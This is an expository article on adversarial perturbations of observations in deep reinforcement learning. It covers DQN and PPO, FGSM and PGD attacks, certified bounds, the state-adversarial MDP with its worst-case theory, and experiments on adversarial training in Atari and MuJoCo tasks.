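# Training deep reinforcement learning policies to withstand adversarial perturbations of their observations

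## How small errors in what an agent observes can ruin its behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses each action based on the input it receives. Researchers have used this method to build agents that drive cars, play video games from the screen image and make simulated robots walk. A small, deliberate change to the network's input, called an adversarial perturbation, can make an agent that plays a game perfectly start losing every point, even though the game itself has not changed. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, counts perturbed observations among the most heavily studied threats to these agents.

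*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. The car's actual position is its true state, and the reading is its observation. If the reading is slightly wrong, a route that would be safe from the reported position can lead into a wall from the actual one. The error may come from an attacker or from the worst case of ordinary sensor noise.

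Adversarial perturbations of observations differ from two similar problems. When the environment's dynamics change, for instance because a robot's leg is heavier than it was in training, the agent still observes the true state correctly. A hostile opponent, such as a rival player, changes the true state by acting in the world, which an attacker who perturbs observations cannot do directly.

### States, rewards and policies

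At each time step, the environment is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then gives a reward r and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. This is a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Published results mostly report the undiscounted total per episode. The natural return is that total without an attack, and the attacked return is the total under a particular attack.

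A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting. It maps an observation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The value V(s) is the discounted return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the action-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

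Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best thing to do next.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) turned this equation into a training method, the deep Q-network (DQN). The network takes in the screen and outputs an estimate of Q for each available action. During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, and it stores every transition (s, a, r, s′) in a memory. The algorithm samples stored transitions at random, which breaks up the correlation between neighbouring frames, and adjusts the weights so that Q(s, a) moves towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). The trained agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.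 DQN therefore suits tasks with a small set of discrete actions, and a perturbation changes the agent's behaviour only if it makes a wrong action's estimate higher than the right one's.

A robot joint needs a torque, which can be any number in a range, and one output per action no longer works. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy network directly, making actions that turned out well more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, is the most common of them in this literature. For each action taken, PPO estimates the advantage A, roughly how much better the action did than the learned value function predicted. It then compares the new policy's probability for that action with the old policy's. Calling the ratio ρ, it maximises the average of

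min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

so that there is nothing to gain from pushing the ratio above 1.2 for a good action or below 0.8 for a bad one. The restraint matters a good deal. On seven simulated robot tasks, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped version −0.39. On such tasks the network's output is the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the agent draws its torques. A perturbed observation shifts that mean, so the behaviour can go wrong by degrees, where a DQN flips from one action to another.

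### Atari games and simulated robots

Most experiments use one of two test beds. The first is a set of games for the Atari 2600, a 1980s console. The agent learns joystick actions from raw pixels, without the hand-crafted features that earlier systems relied on (*Learning to Play*, 2026). Mnih and colleagues shrank each frame to 84 × 84 grey pixels and stacked the last four, since a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The agent therefore receives 28,224 input numbers, and an attacker can alter any of them.

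The reward in these games is the change in score, so a return is easy to interpret. In Pong, according to the standard software's documentation (Farama Foundation, *Pong*), the player gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when it passes the player's own. A game runs to 21 points, so the return lies between −21 and 21. In Freeway, the player steers a chicken through lanes of traffic and scores one point per crossing (Farama Foundation, *Freeway*).

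MuJoCo, the second test bed, is a physics simulator in which the agent observes a short list of measurements instead of an image. Farama Foundation's *Hopper* describes a one-legged figure with 11 observed numbers (heights, angles and velocities) and three torques to set. At each step, the agent receives 1 point for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends when the figure falls or after 1,000 steps. A hopper that stands still would score about 1,000, and one that averages two metres per second would score about 3,000. A return well below 1,000 usually means an early fall. Other MuJoCo bodies are far more complex. The current humanoid has 348 observed numbers and 17 torques, according to Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*.

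### Budgets and gradient attacks

An attacker who could replace the observation with anything at all would make the problem trivial, so researchers set a budget ε. Under the usual l-infinity norm, the attacker may change every coordinate of the observation at every step, but none of them by more than ε. The perturbation set B(s) contains all the observations within that limit of the true state s. For Atari, researchers scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and a common budget is 1/255, a single brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. In MuJoCo the coordinates have different units, metres for one and radians per second for another, and the budget applies after normalisation. (Papers on DQN and PPO also use the letter ε for training settings that have nothing to do with attacks.)

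*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traces the large effect of tiny perturbations to the number of inputs. Suppose one unit in the network computes a weighted sum of the 28,224 Atari inputs, and every weight has size 0.1. An attacker who moves each input by one brightness level, or 1/255, in the direction that raises the sum will raise it by 28,224 × 0.1 / 255, or about 11. If each input moved by the same amount up or down at random, the changes would mostly cancel and the typical shift would be below 0.07. Random noise is therefore a poor test of how a network will perform against a chosen perturbation.

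The attacker can find the right direction for each input from the gradient, which measures how a loss J responds to a small change in that input. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full step:

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇J(s))

In image classification, J measures the error against the correct label. A policy has no correct label, so attackers treat the action it currently ranks highest as the label and raise J by making that action less likely. DQN picks the action with the highest Q-value, and most tiny changes to the observation do not alter that choice, so the gradient is zero. The attacker therefore first uses a softmax function to convert the Q-values into probabilities that vary smoothly, but the agent still picks the action with the highest Q-value.

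FGSM would be exact if the network were linear. Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes better with curvature because it takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

ŝ ← Π[ ŝ + α · sign(∇J(ŝ)) ]

The projection Π moves any coordinate that has left B(s) back to the edge. Attackers often run the search several times, each from a random point in B(s). In image classification, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that restarts from 100,000 random points ended at very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

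PGD can still fail to find an adversarial perturbation when one exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in which a network still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points, but an exhaustive search within the same perturbation budget found a version that it classified as a two. A policy that withstands PGD may therefore still be vulnerable to perturbations that PGD did not find.

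### Bounds that hold for every attack

The alternative is to compute bounds on the network's output over the whole of B(s). Suppose a neuron with inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4 computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and outputs max(0, z), a function known as ReLU. With no attack, z is 0.1. If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, z can change by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 either way, so it lies in the interval [−0.2, 0.4]. ReLU never decreases as z increases, so applying it to both ends of the interval shows that the output stays between 0 and 0.4 under any attack within this budget. Gowal and colleagues repeat this calculation layer by layer, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. For a DQN, if the lower bound on the preferred action's Q-value is above the upper bounds on all the others, no perturbation in B(s) can change the agent's choice.

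The interval is exact for a single neuron but becomes loose across a network, because interval arithmetic ignores that neurons share inputs. Subtracting the output of an identical neuron with the same inputs from that of the first always gives 0, but interval arithmetic returns [−0.4, 0.4]. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives the example of a toy network with two inputs and two hidden layers, where interval arithmetic returns [−56, 32] but the true range is [−33, 18.89]. Computing the true range is NP-hard in general, which rules it out for large networks.

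Convex relaxation methods fall in between. For the neuron above, the graph of ReLU has a kink at z = 0, inside the interval. The relaxation replaces the graph with the region between two straight lines, bounding the output below by 0 and above by ⅔(z + 0.2), the line that joins the graph's two end points. That region is convex, hence the name. Because the bounds on each neuron are linear, the method can pass them through the layers as linear functions of the original input, which preserves much of the dependence between neurons. The region contains every input-output pair the neuron can produce on the interval and some it cannot, so the resulting bounds are always valid but usually pessimistic. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) extended the calculation to general network architectures, and Zhang and colleagues use the resulting software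 when they train policies.

### What attacks did to undefended agents

The first attacks on trained policies date from 2017. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied FGSM to agents for four Atari games, trained with DQN and two policy gradient methods, TRPO and A3C. In many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level, so saving the image in 8-bit form would erase the perturbation. At this budget the attacker must therefore change the numbers after the image has left the camera or the console, a strong assumption that larger budgets do not need. When the attacker could concentrate the same total change in a few pixels (a budget in the l1 norm), the best perturbation in one Pong scene added a fake ball below the real one.

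In those white-box attacks, the attacker had the policy's own weights. Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on a different policy trained for the same game and applied them to the target policy's observations. These did less damage, and less still when the two policies came from different training algorithms, but the damage remained significant in most games. DQN agents were more fragile than the others. Each average covered ten episodes and at most three policies per game and algorithm, so the ranking of the algorithms is less reliable than the general finding. A second early paper, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), mapped which action a policy chose as its input moved along the FGSM direction, and found that small shifts could change the choice drastically.

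Zhang and colleagues later measured the damage by attacking ordinary DQN agents with ten-step PGD and a budget of 1/255 per pixel. Averaged over 50 episodes, the return in Pong fell from 21 to −21, so an agent that had won every point now lost every point. The return fell from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. Attacks also harmed their undefended PPO hopper far more than random noise did. It earned an average of 3,168 with clean observations, 2,915 with random noise within a budget of 0.075, and 734 under the strongest attack with the same budget.

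Some agents are less fragile. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested undefended agents on a moon-landing task and a highway-driving task at budgets up to 0.05. They measured return as a percentage of the clean return, averaged over the budgets. On the landing task, a DQN agent kept 79% under FGSM, and an agent trained with SAC, another method for continuous actions, kept 59% under PGD. The highway agents lost at most 3%. One of them, trained with PPO, scored exactly 100% under every attack and also under every defence that distorted its input. One would expect this of a policy that does much the same thing whatever it observes, and that sort of robustness is worth little.

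In the same tests the DQN lander kept 85% under PGD, so the ten-step attack did less harm than the one-step attack. The step size may be part of the reason. Each step was a tenth of the budget, so a coordinate that starts unperturbed reaches the edge of B(s) only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. Both attacks are also designed only to make the preferred action less likely at the current moment, and a wrong thrust may be harmless at one moment but cause a crash at another. The optimal attacker, which lowers the return as far as the budget allows, would have to plan over the whole episode. Later work approximates it by training the attacker with reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues defined it exactly in their state-adversarial Markov decision process.

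## The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang and colleagues extend the ordinary Markov decision process with an attacker between the environment and the agent. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) is a tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ). S, A and γ are the states, actions and discount factor of the ordinary process, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. The new item, B, assigns a perturbation set B(s) to every true state s. The attacker is a function ν that picks one observation, ν(s), from B(s).

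At each step, the attacker sees the true state s and shows the agent ν(s). The agent draws an action from π(· | ν(s)), its policy's distribution over actions given that observation. The environment then produces the reward and next state based only on s and the action.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker looks only at the current state, follows the same rule at every step and does not randomise. FGSM fits this description because the same state and network weights always produce the same perturbation. The attacker is otherwise powerful, since it knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the rewards.

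A two-state SA-MDP is enough to work through the theory. A lamp lights up on the left (state L) or on the right (state R), and the agent presses a button on one side. It earns 1 if the button is on the same side as the light and 0 otherwise. The next state is L or R with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The discount factor is 0.9. The attacker may show the agent either side, so B(L) = B(R) = {L, R}. Without an attack, a policy that presses the side it observes earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An attacker who always shows the wrong side reduces this to 0.

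### The worst-case value of a fixed policy

When the policy and the attacker are both fixed, they act together as a single policy that takes action a in state s with probability π(a | ν(s)). The ordinary Bellman equation then gives its value. To find the worst case, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose the most damaging observation in each state:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

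Here V(s) is the worst-case value, the agent's expected return from s under its optimal attacker. Because the minimum includes the future value γV(s′), this attacker plans over the whole episode, unlike FGSM and PGD.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so one solves it iteratively, starting with any guess for V, substituting it into the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. This works because the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most c in every state. For a given observation ŝ, the immediate reward is the same under both, and the future term is γ times an average of V(s′), so it differs by at most γc. Since this bound holds for every ŝ, the minima over ŝ also differ by at most γc. Each update therefore multiplies the largest difference between the guesses by at most γ, and the Banach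 fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is exactly one solution and that every starting guess converges to it.

For the matching policy in the lamp example, suppose the initial value estimate is 10 in both states. The attacker shows the wrong side, so the immediate reward is 0 and the new value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The next two rounds give 8.1 and 7.29, and after 44 rounds the value is below 0.1.

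An agent that flips a coin behaves the same way whatever it observes, so the attacker has no influence over it. It earns 0.5 per step on average, for a discounted total of 5 from either state. An agent that always presses left also ignores its observation. Starting from L, it earns 1 now and an average of 0.5 per step afterwards, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Starting from R, it earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

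The same calculation is infeasible for an Atari agent because each round has to go through every state and every observation in each B(s). Even if the attacker could only raise each of the 28,224 inputs by one brightness level, lower it by one or leave it unchanged, B(s) would contain 3^28,224 observations, a number with more than 13,000 digits.

### With the policy fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP

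From the attacker's side, a fixed policy is just part of the environment. The attacker is in state s, its "action" is the observation ŝ it shows, and its reward is whatever the agent earns, with the sign reversed. In the compact form that *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) uses, where the reward depends only on the state and the action, the attacker's transition probabilities and rewards are:

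p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

r̂(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a | ŝ) R(s, a)

Zhang and colleagues keep the attacker within its budget by giving it a large negative reward for any observation outside B(s). If the agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, anything below −10 is large enough, because an attacker that stays within the budget receives at worst −1 per step forever, a discounted total of −10.

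Standard results on MDPs now apply to the attacker. There is an optimal attacker that does the most possible damage from every state, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. The assumptions about ν therefore don't weaken the attacker, as long as the agent's policy has no memory. The attacker can also learn by trial and error with any reinforcement learning algorithm. It only has to run the agent and observe the rewards, without access to the network's weights or gradients.

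Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, solved a small grid world this way. The agent earns 1 for reaching a target and −1 for each visit to a trap, and the attacker may report the agent's position as any of the four cells next to the true one. The policy was stored in a table with one entry per cell, not in a neural network. Without an attack the agent always reached the target, but the optimal attacker repeatedly steered it into a trap. Some of the fragility therefore comes from the policy's reliance on correct observations, and a smoother or more accurate network would not remove it.

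McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the reduction to attackers who can also change actions, rewards or true states, and to agents that remember a limited stretch of the past. They also prove that the time needed to compute the optimal attack grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and of the policy. (For images, of course, the number of states is itself astronomical.)

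Their own experiment uses a 10 × 10 grid with lava cells. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 whenever it enters lava. The attacker can interfere only in two corners of the grid, and everywhere else B(s) contains only s. The optimal attack on observations cut the return of the best ordinary policy from 3 to −100. Another route runs between the two corners and earns 3 whatever the attacker does. So when the budget varies across states, an agent can sometimes protect itself by avoiding those where its observations can be attacked.

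### With the attacker fixed, the agent faces a partially observable one

Now suppose the attacker's rule is fixed and the agent may adapt to it. The agent sees only an observation whose probabilities depend on the true state, so its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of decisions with unreliable sensors. Zhang and colleagues prove this in their 2021 paper by treating ν(ŝ | s) as the sensor's error probabilities.

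In the lamp example, if the attacker always swaps the two sides, the agent's observation is always wrong, and an agent that presses the side opposite to the one it observes earns 10. If the attacker then reports the truth, the same agent earns 0. Success against one fixed attacker is therefore no evidence of a high worst-case value, because the worst case allows the attacker to respond to the policy.

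The inverting agent needs no memory, because each lamp is independent of the one before. In most POMDPs, however, memory helps. An agent that knows roughly where it was and which way it moved can rule out some of the positions consistent with its current observation. In the 2021 grid world, a POMDP solver searched for the best response to the attacker that had driven the original agent into the trap. It produced a controller with eight internal memory states, which earned close to the full reward despite the attack. The attacker was fixed and could not adapt to this controller.

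The two problems differ greatly in difficulty. McMahan and colleagues describe defence as a Stackelberg game in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker then chooses its best response. They prove that finding even an approximately optimal defence against attacks on observations is NP-hard, including when neither side may use memory, because finding a best response to one known attacker amounts to solving a POMDP. The difficulty comes from the agent's unreliable observations, since an optimal defence can be computed in polynomial time when the agent sees the true state and a hostile attacker can change only actions, rewards or the state itself.

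### No policy need be best in every state

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that in an SA-MDP, by contrast, the best policy may have to choose actions randomly, and there may be no policy that is best from every state. Both problems occur in the lamp example, where the discounted returns are as follows.

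| Policy | No attack | Attacker who always swaps | Optimal attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the observed side | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Press the opposite side | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always press left | 5.5 from L, 4.5 from R | 5.5 from L, 4.5 from R | 5.5 from L, 4.5 from R |
| Always press right | 4.5 from L, 5.5 from R | 4.5 from L, 5.5 from R | 4.5 from L, 5.5 from R |

Coin-flipping earns 5 from both states under its optimal attacker. Each of the four deterministic policies without memory earns less than 5 from at least one state, so none of them matches coin-flipping from both.

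If the lamp is equally likely to start on either side, though, a policy that always presses left also averages 5, so randomness does not help on average. It can matter more in other environments, such as Zhang and colleagues' example with three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99, where the attacker may show the policy any state. The best ordinary policy earns 100 without an attack and 0 with one. From the first state, a policy that flips a coin still earns 50 under attack, while no deterministic policy earns more than about 34.

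The table also shows why no policy is best in every state. Always pressing left earns 5.5 from L, and always pressing right earns 5.5 from R, so a policy that was best in every state would have to earn at least 5.5 from both. In an ordinary MDP, the agent can choose its action separately for each state, so improving its choice in one state never forces a worse choice in another. In an SA-MDP, the attacker can make two states look alike, and the agent must then respond the same way in both.

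Zhang and colleagues proved this only for policies without memory and suggested that policies with memory might behave differently. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, went back to the three-state example and proved that memory does not solve the problem. Memory does not solve it for the lamps either. If the attacker always shows L, the agent presses left at the first step with some probability q that cannot depend on the true state. It therefore earns q on average if the state is L and 1 − q if it is R. Every later lamp is a fresh coin toss about which the agent knows nothing, and those steps are worth 4.5 in total. The values of the two starting states therefore add up to at most q + (1 − q) + 2 × 4.5 = 10, however much the agent remembers, whereas a policy that was best in both states would need a sum of 11.

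Kaplowitz and colleagues also prove that a finite SA-MDP always has an optimal robust policy once the probabilities of the starting states are given, provided that both the agent and the attacker may use memory and randomness. These policies are exactly the ones that belong to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. With both lamps equally likely at the start, a coin-flipping agent and an attacker who always shows L form such a pair. Most training algorithms already aim for a high average over starting states, so their goal remains meaningful even when no policy is best in every state. But without such a policy, there is no Bellman equation for the best robust policy of the kind that DQN relies on, because a solution to that equation would be best in every state. If the attacker may only show observations that call for the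 same action as the true state, such a policy does exist, because the ordinary optimal policy stays optimal under attack.

Whether memory helps the agent depends on the environment, since the attacker may have memory too. Kaplowitz and colleagues built a two-step game in which the agent's worst-case value is 0.25 when neither side has memory and 0 when both do. With memory, the attacker can choose its false observation based on the agent's first move, which hurts the agent more than its own memory helps. In a short version of Freeway, with 12 decisions of 30 frames each, memory on both sides helped the agent. Its value was 0.857 without an attacker, 0.817 under attack when both sides had memory, and about 0.759 under attack when neither did. Kaplowitz and colleagues started this game from one of two similar screens at random, because with the standard starting screen a fixed sequence of moves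 was optimal, so the agent could ignore the image and the attacker had no effect.

These values could be computed because any SA-MDP can be rewritten as a game for which solvers already exist. Each step becomes two half-steps, one in which only the attacker's choice counts and one in which only the agent's does. The solver then narrows an upper and a lower bound on the value until they almost meet. On randomly generated games, every two extra steps multiplied the running time by 20 to 30, so this method is far too slow for full-length episodes.

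### How much return an attack can take away

Even if the best robust policy is out of reach, a limit on the damage to a given policy would be useful. Zhang and colleagues derive one from the total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. With two actions, it is simply the difference in the probability of pressing left. Let D be the largest distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ) over all true states s and all observations ŝ in B(s). Then, for every state,

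value without an attack − worst-case value ≤ α · D

with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|, where max|R| is the largest reward in absolute size. In the lamp example, α is 2 × (1 + 90) × 1 = 182.

This constant is slightly too small because the original proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one of its two terms, as Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The corrected constant is 2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)², or 200 for the lamps.

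One can check the corrected value by imagining two copies of an episode, one attacked and one not. As long as both copies are in the same state, they can be coupled so that they choose different actions with probability at most D. The chance that they have parted by step t, counting from 0, is therefore at most (t + 1)D. Until then their rewards are equal, and afterwards the rewards differ by at most 2 · max|R| per step. The expected loss is thus at most

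2 · max|R| · D · (1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = 2 · max|R| · D / (1 − γ)²

The correction matters in principle because the original inequality can fail. For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step until it makes a fatal mistake and −1 per step from then on, with γ = 0.9. If an attacker can raise the probability of the mistake from 0 to 0.001 per step, the agent's expected discounted return falls by 0.198. The original constant allows a loss of only 0.182, while the corrected one allows 0.200.

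For the lamps, by contrast, the bound is very loose. An agent that presses the observed side with probability 0.6 and the other side with probability 0.4 has D = 0.2. It earns 6 without an attack and 4 under the optimal one, a loss of 2, but the corrected bound allows a loss of 40. For the matching policy, D is 1 and the bound is 200. Every policy earns between 0 and 10, so a bound above 10 is uninformative. The bound falls below 10 only if D is below 10/200 = 0.05, or about 0.055 with the original constant. An agent with D = 0.05 presses the observed side with probability 0.525, which is almost random.

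For any agent that favours the observed side, the true loss in this example is exactly 10 · D, a twentieth of the corrected bound. A factor of ten comes from the bound covering cases where one wrong action ruins every later step, as in the environment with the fatal mistake, whereas pressing a wrong button here loses only one point. The other factor of two comes from the bound allowing rewards of either sign. Since the bound is almost exact for the fatal mistake, no smaller constant could hold for all environments. A tighter limit must use knowledge of the particular task, such as how quickly the agent can recover from an error.

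The bound is looser for longer horizons. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the corrected constant is 20,000 for rewards between 0 and 1. The return then cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below 0.005. A trained DQN agent does not randomise, so if no permitted perturbation changes its action in any state, D is 0 and the bound guarantees no loss. Otherwise D is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

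Because D is a maximum over all states, a single fragile state can also make the bound useless, even if the agent almost never visits it. Andam and colleagues replace this maximum with an average over the states that the policy visits without an attack, giving later steps less weight. Within each state, they still use in practice the distance for the most damaging permitted observation. The average is also closer to what training can measure, since the agent collects its data from the states it visits.

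A small D limits the loss from an attack but does not make the return high. The agent that always presses left has D = 0 and loses nothing to an attack, but without an attack it earns only half as much as the matching policy. The smoothness regularisers derived from the bound therefore add a penalty on D to the ordinary training objective. Researchers usually find the weight of that penalty by trial and error because, as Andam and colleagues point out, a weight as large as α would make the penalty outweigh the reward.

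## Training on attacked observations

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust by attacking them during training. For each batch of images, the training program computes perturbations that increase the current network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly. The version by Mądry and colleagues, which uses PGD, became the standard defence. In 2017 several groups applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, attacking the agent's observations during training and relying on the learning algorithm to find a policy that worked despite the attacks.

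Classifiers have an advantage over reinforcement learning agents when training on attacked inputs. A perturbed picture of a cat keeps the label "cat", so the classifier receives the right answer along with the attacked input. An agent has to learn by trial and error, while under attack, which actions bring reward.

### Attacked frames in a DQN's memory

In a DQN, the attack enters through the memory of stored transitions. When the game is in true state s, the attacker uses the network's current weights to compute a perturbed frame ŝ, and the agent picks its action a from the Q-values for ŝ. The game responds to that action from s, so the reward r is genuine. If the attacker perturbs the next frame as well, the memory receives (ŝ, a, r, ŝ′), and later training moves

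Q(ŝ, a) towards r + γ · max Q(ŝ′, a′)

If a perturbed frame makes the agent miss the ball in Pong, the lost point lowers the Q-value of the action it took on that frame. The learning algorithm needs no change. Unlike in classifier training, a stored frame keeps the perturbation computed for the network's earlier weights, so the agent trains partly against outdated attacks.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, tested this in Pong and Breakout. Once a DQN had almost finished learning, they used FGSM to perturb each frame with a fixed probability and a budget of 0.004, about one brightness level. With 20% or 40% of frames attacked, the return fell and then recovered, and the resulting policies played almost as well as the original when not attacked. With 80% or 100%, the agents did not recover during the experiment. When FGSM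 perturbed every frame at test time, agents trained under attack did better than those that were not. Zhang and colleagues report that the Pong score rose from −21 to −5, which means the agent still lost clearly.

Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the memory holds a critical mass of attacked frames. Suppose the memory holds 200,000 transitions, training draws batches of 32, and the attacker perturbs 20% of frames. After 10,000 steps, only about one batch in four contains an attacked frame. Once new transitions have replaced all the old ones, a typical batch contains six attacked frames. This slow accumulation would explain the delay, but not the failure when 80% of frames are attacked, because attacked frames then accumulate four times as fast. The agent more likely fails at 80% because it rarely scores under almost constant attack, and so has few successes to learn from.

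### Attacks during policy-gradient training

Some policy gradient methods, including A3C, TRPO and PPO, do not store transitions long term. The agent acts with its current policy while the attacker perturbs its observations, and the algorithm then updates the policy and discards the data. The perturbations used in training therefore stay close to those that would work against the current weights.

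Kos and Song, in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, retrained a successful Pong agent this way with the A3C algorithm, adding either random noise or an FGSM perturbation to every frame. The agent became resilient to FGSM, even at perturbation sizes well above or below the one used in training. Kos and Song called the results preliminary and warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed. Another cause for concern was that their map of the policy's choices around one frame looked even more fragmented after retraining.

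Also in 2017, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues added attacks to the training of simulated robots in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*. At each step, with some probability, they moved the input along the gradient of the squared size of the policy's mean action, which pushes the robot towards violent movements. They used the gradient itself, rather than only its sign as in FGSM, because angles and velocities have different units. Their policies failed to converge if attacks were frequent from the start, so they raised the probability of an attack every 200 iterations. Even then, outcomes varied so much that they trained 15 agents of each kind and reported the one with the best learning curve. Their published results cover perturbations of the robot's physical parameters and true state, but they left out the results for perturbed observations for lack of space.

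In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) designed a stronger attack than that of Huang and colleagues, which made the preferred action less likely but may only lead the agent to its second-best choice. Pattanaik and colleagues instead raised the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value. They tried several step lengths along the gradient and kept the observation that led to the worst action for the true state. They also adapted the attack to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which stores past transitions, as DQN does, and trains one network to output an action and a second, the critic, to estimate its Q-value. Agents that continued their training under these attacks received more reward across a wide range of masses, pole lengths and other physical settings. These settings change the environment's dynamics, and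 Pattanaik and colleagues did not test whether the retrained agents withstood attacks on their observations.

The evidence for adversarial training against perturbed observations thus came from two papers, both of which tested the retrained agents on Atari games with FGSM attacks.

### The 2020 retest

Zhang and colleagues attacked half of all frames or steps during training, then tested the agents with stronger attacks. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. The attacked return was measured under ten-step PGD for DQN and under the most damaging of five attacks for PPO.

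| Task | Ordinary agent, natural | Ordinary agent, attacked | Adversarially trained, natural | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (DQN) | 21 | −21 | 10.1 | −21 |
| Freeway (DQN) | 34 | 0 | 25.4 | 0 |
| BankHeist (DQN) | 1,308 | 56 | 1,126 | 9 |
| Hopper (PPO) | 3,168 | 734 | 174 | 42 |
| Walker2d (PPO) | 4,620 | 914 | −11 | −12 |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 5,271 | 884 | 234 | 98 |

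The Pong agent's natural return fell by half, and it still lost every point under attack. The hopper's return of 174 suggests that it fell over early. When every training step was attacked, the hopper's natural return was 6. The results for DDPG were less extreme. Training with attacks on half the steps lowered the attacked return on three of five tasks, including a drop from 606 to 41 for the hopper, and raised it slightly on the other two.

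Each PPO result in the table comes from a single trained agent, which is weak evidence given how much Mandlekar and colleagues' agents varied. Still, PPO collapsed on all three tasks, whether the attacks came on half the steps or all of them, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

### Why the early training failed

Weak attacks were part of the problem. An agent can learn to resist FGSM's single-step perturbations and remain vulnerable to those that PGD finds. Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in Pattanaik and colleagues' attack on DDPG. The attack's gradient measured how bad the agent's action would be in the perturbed state ŝ, although the agent is actually in s.

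The retest has a similar flaw. PPO learns a value V(s) for each state but no Q-values for actions, so Zhang and colleagues trained their PPO agents on an attack that searches for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). An observation in which the hopper seems about to fall has a low value, but the action the policy takes in response may do little harm if the hopper is actually upright. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. Their PPO results are therefore weak evidence about training on strong attacks.

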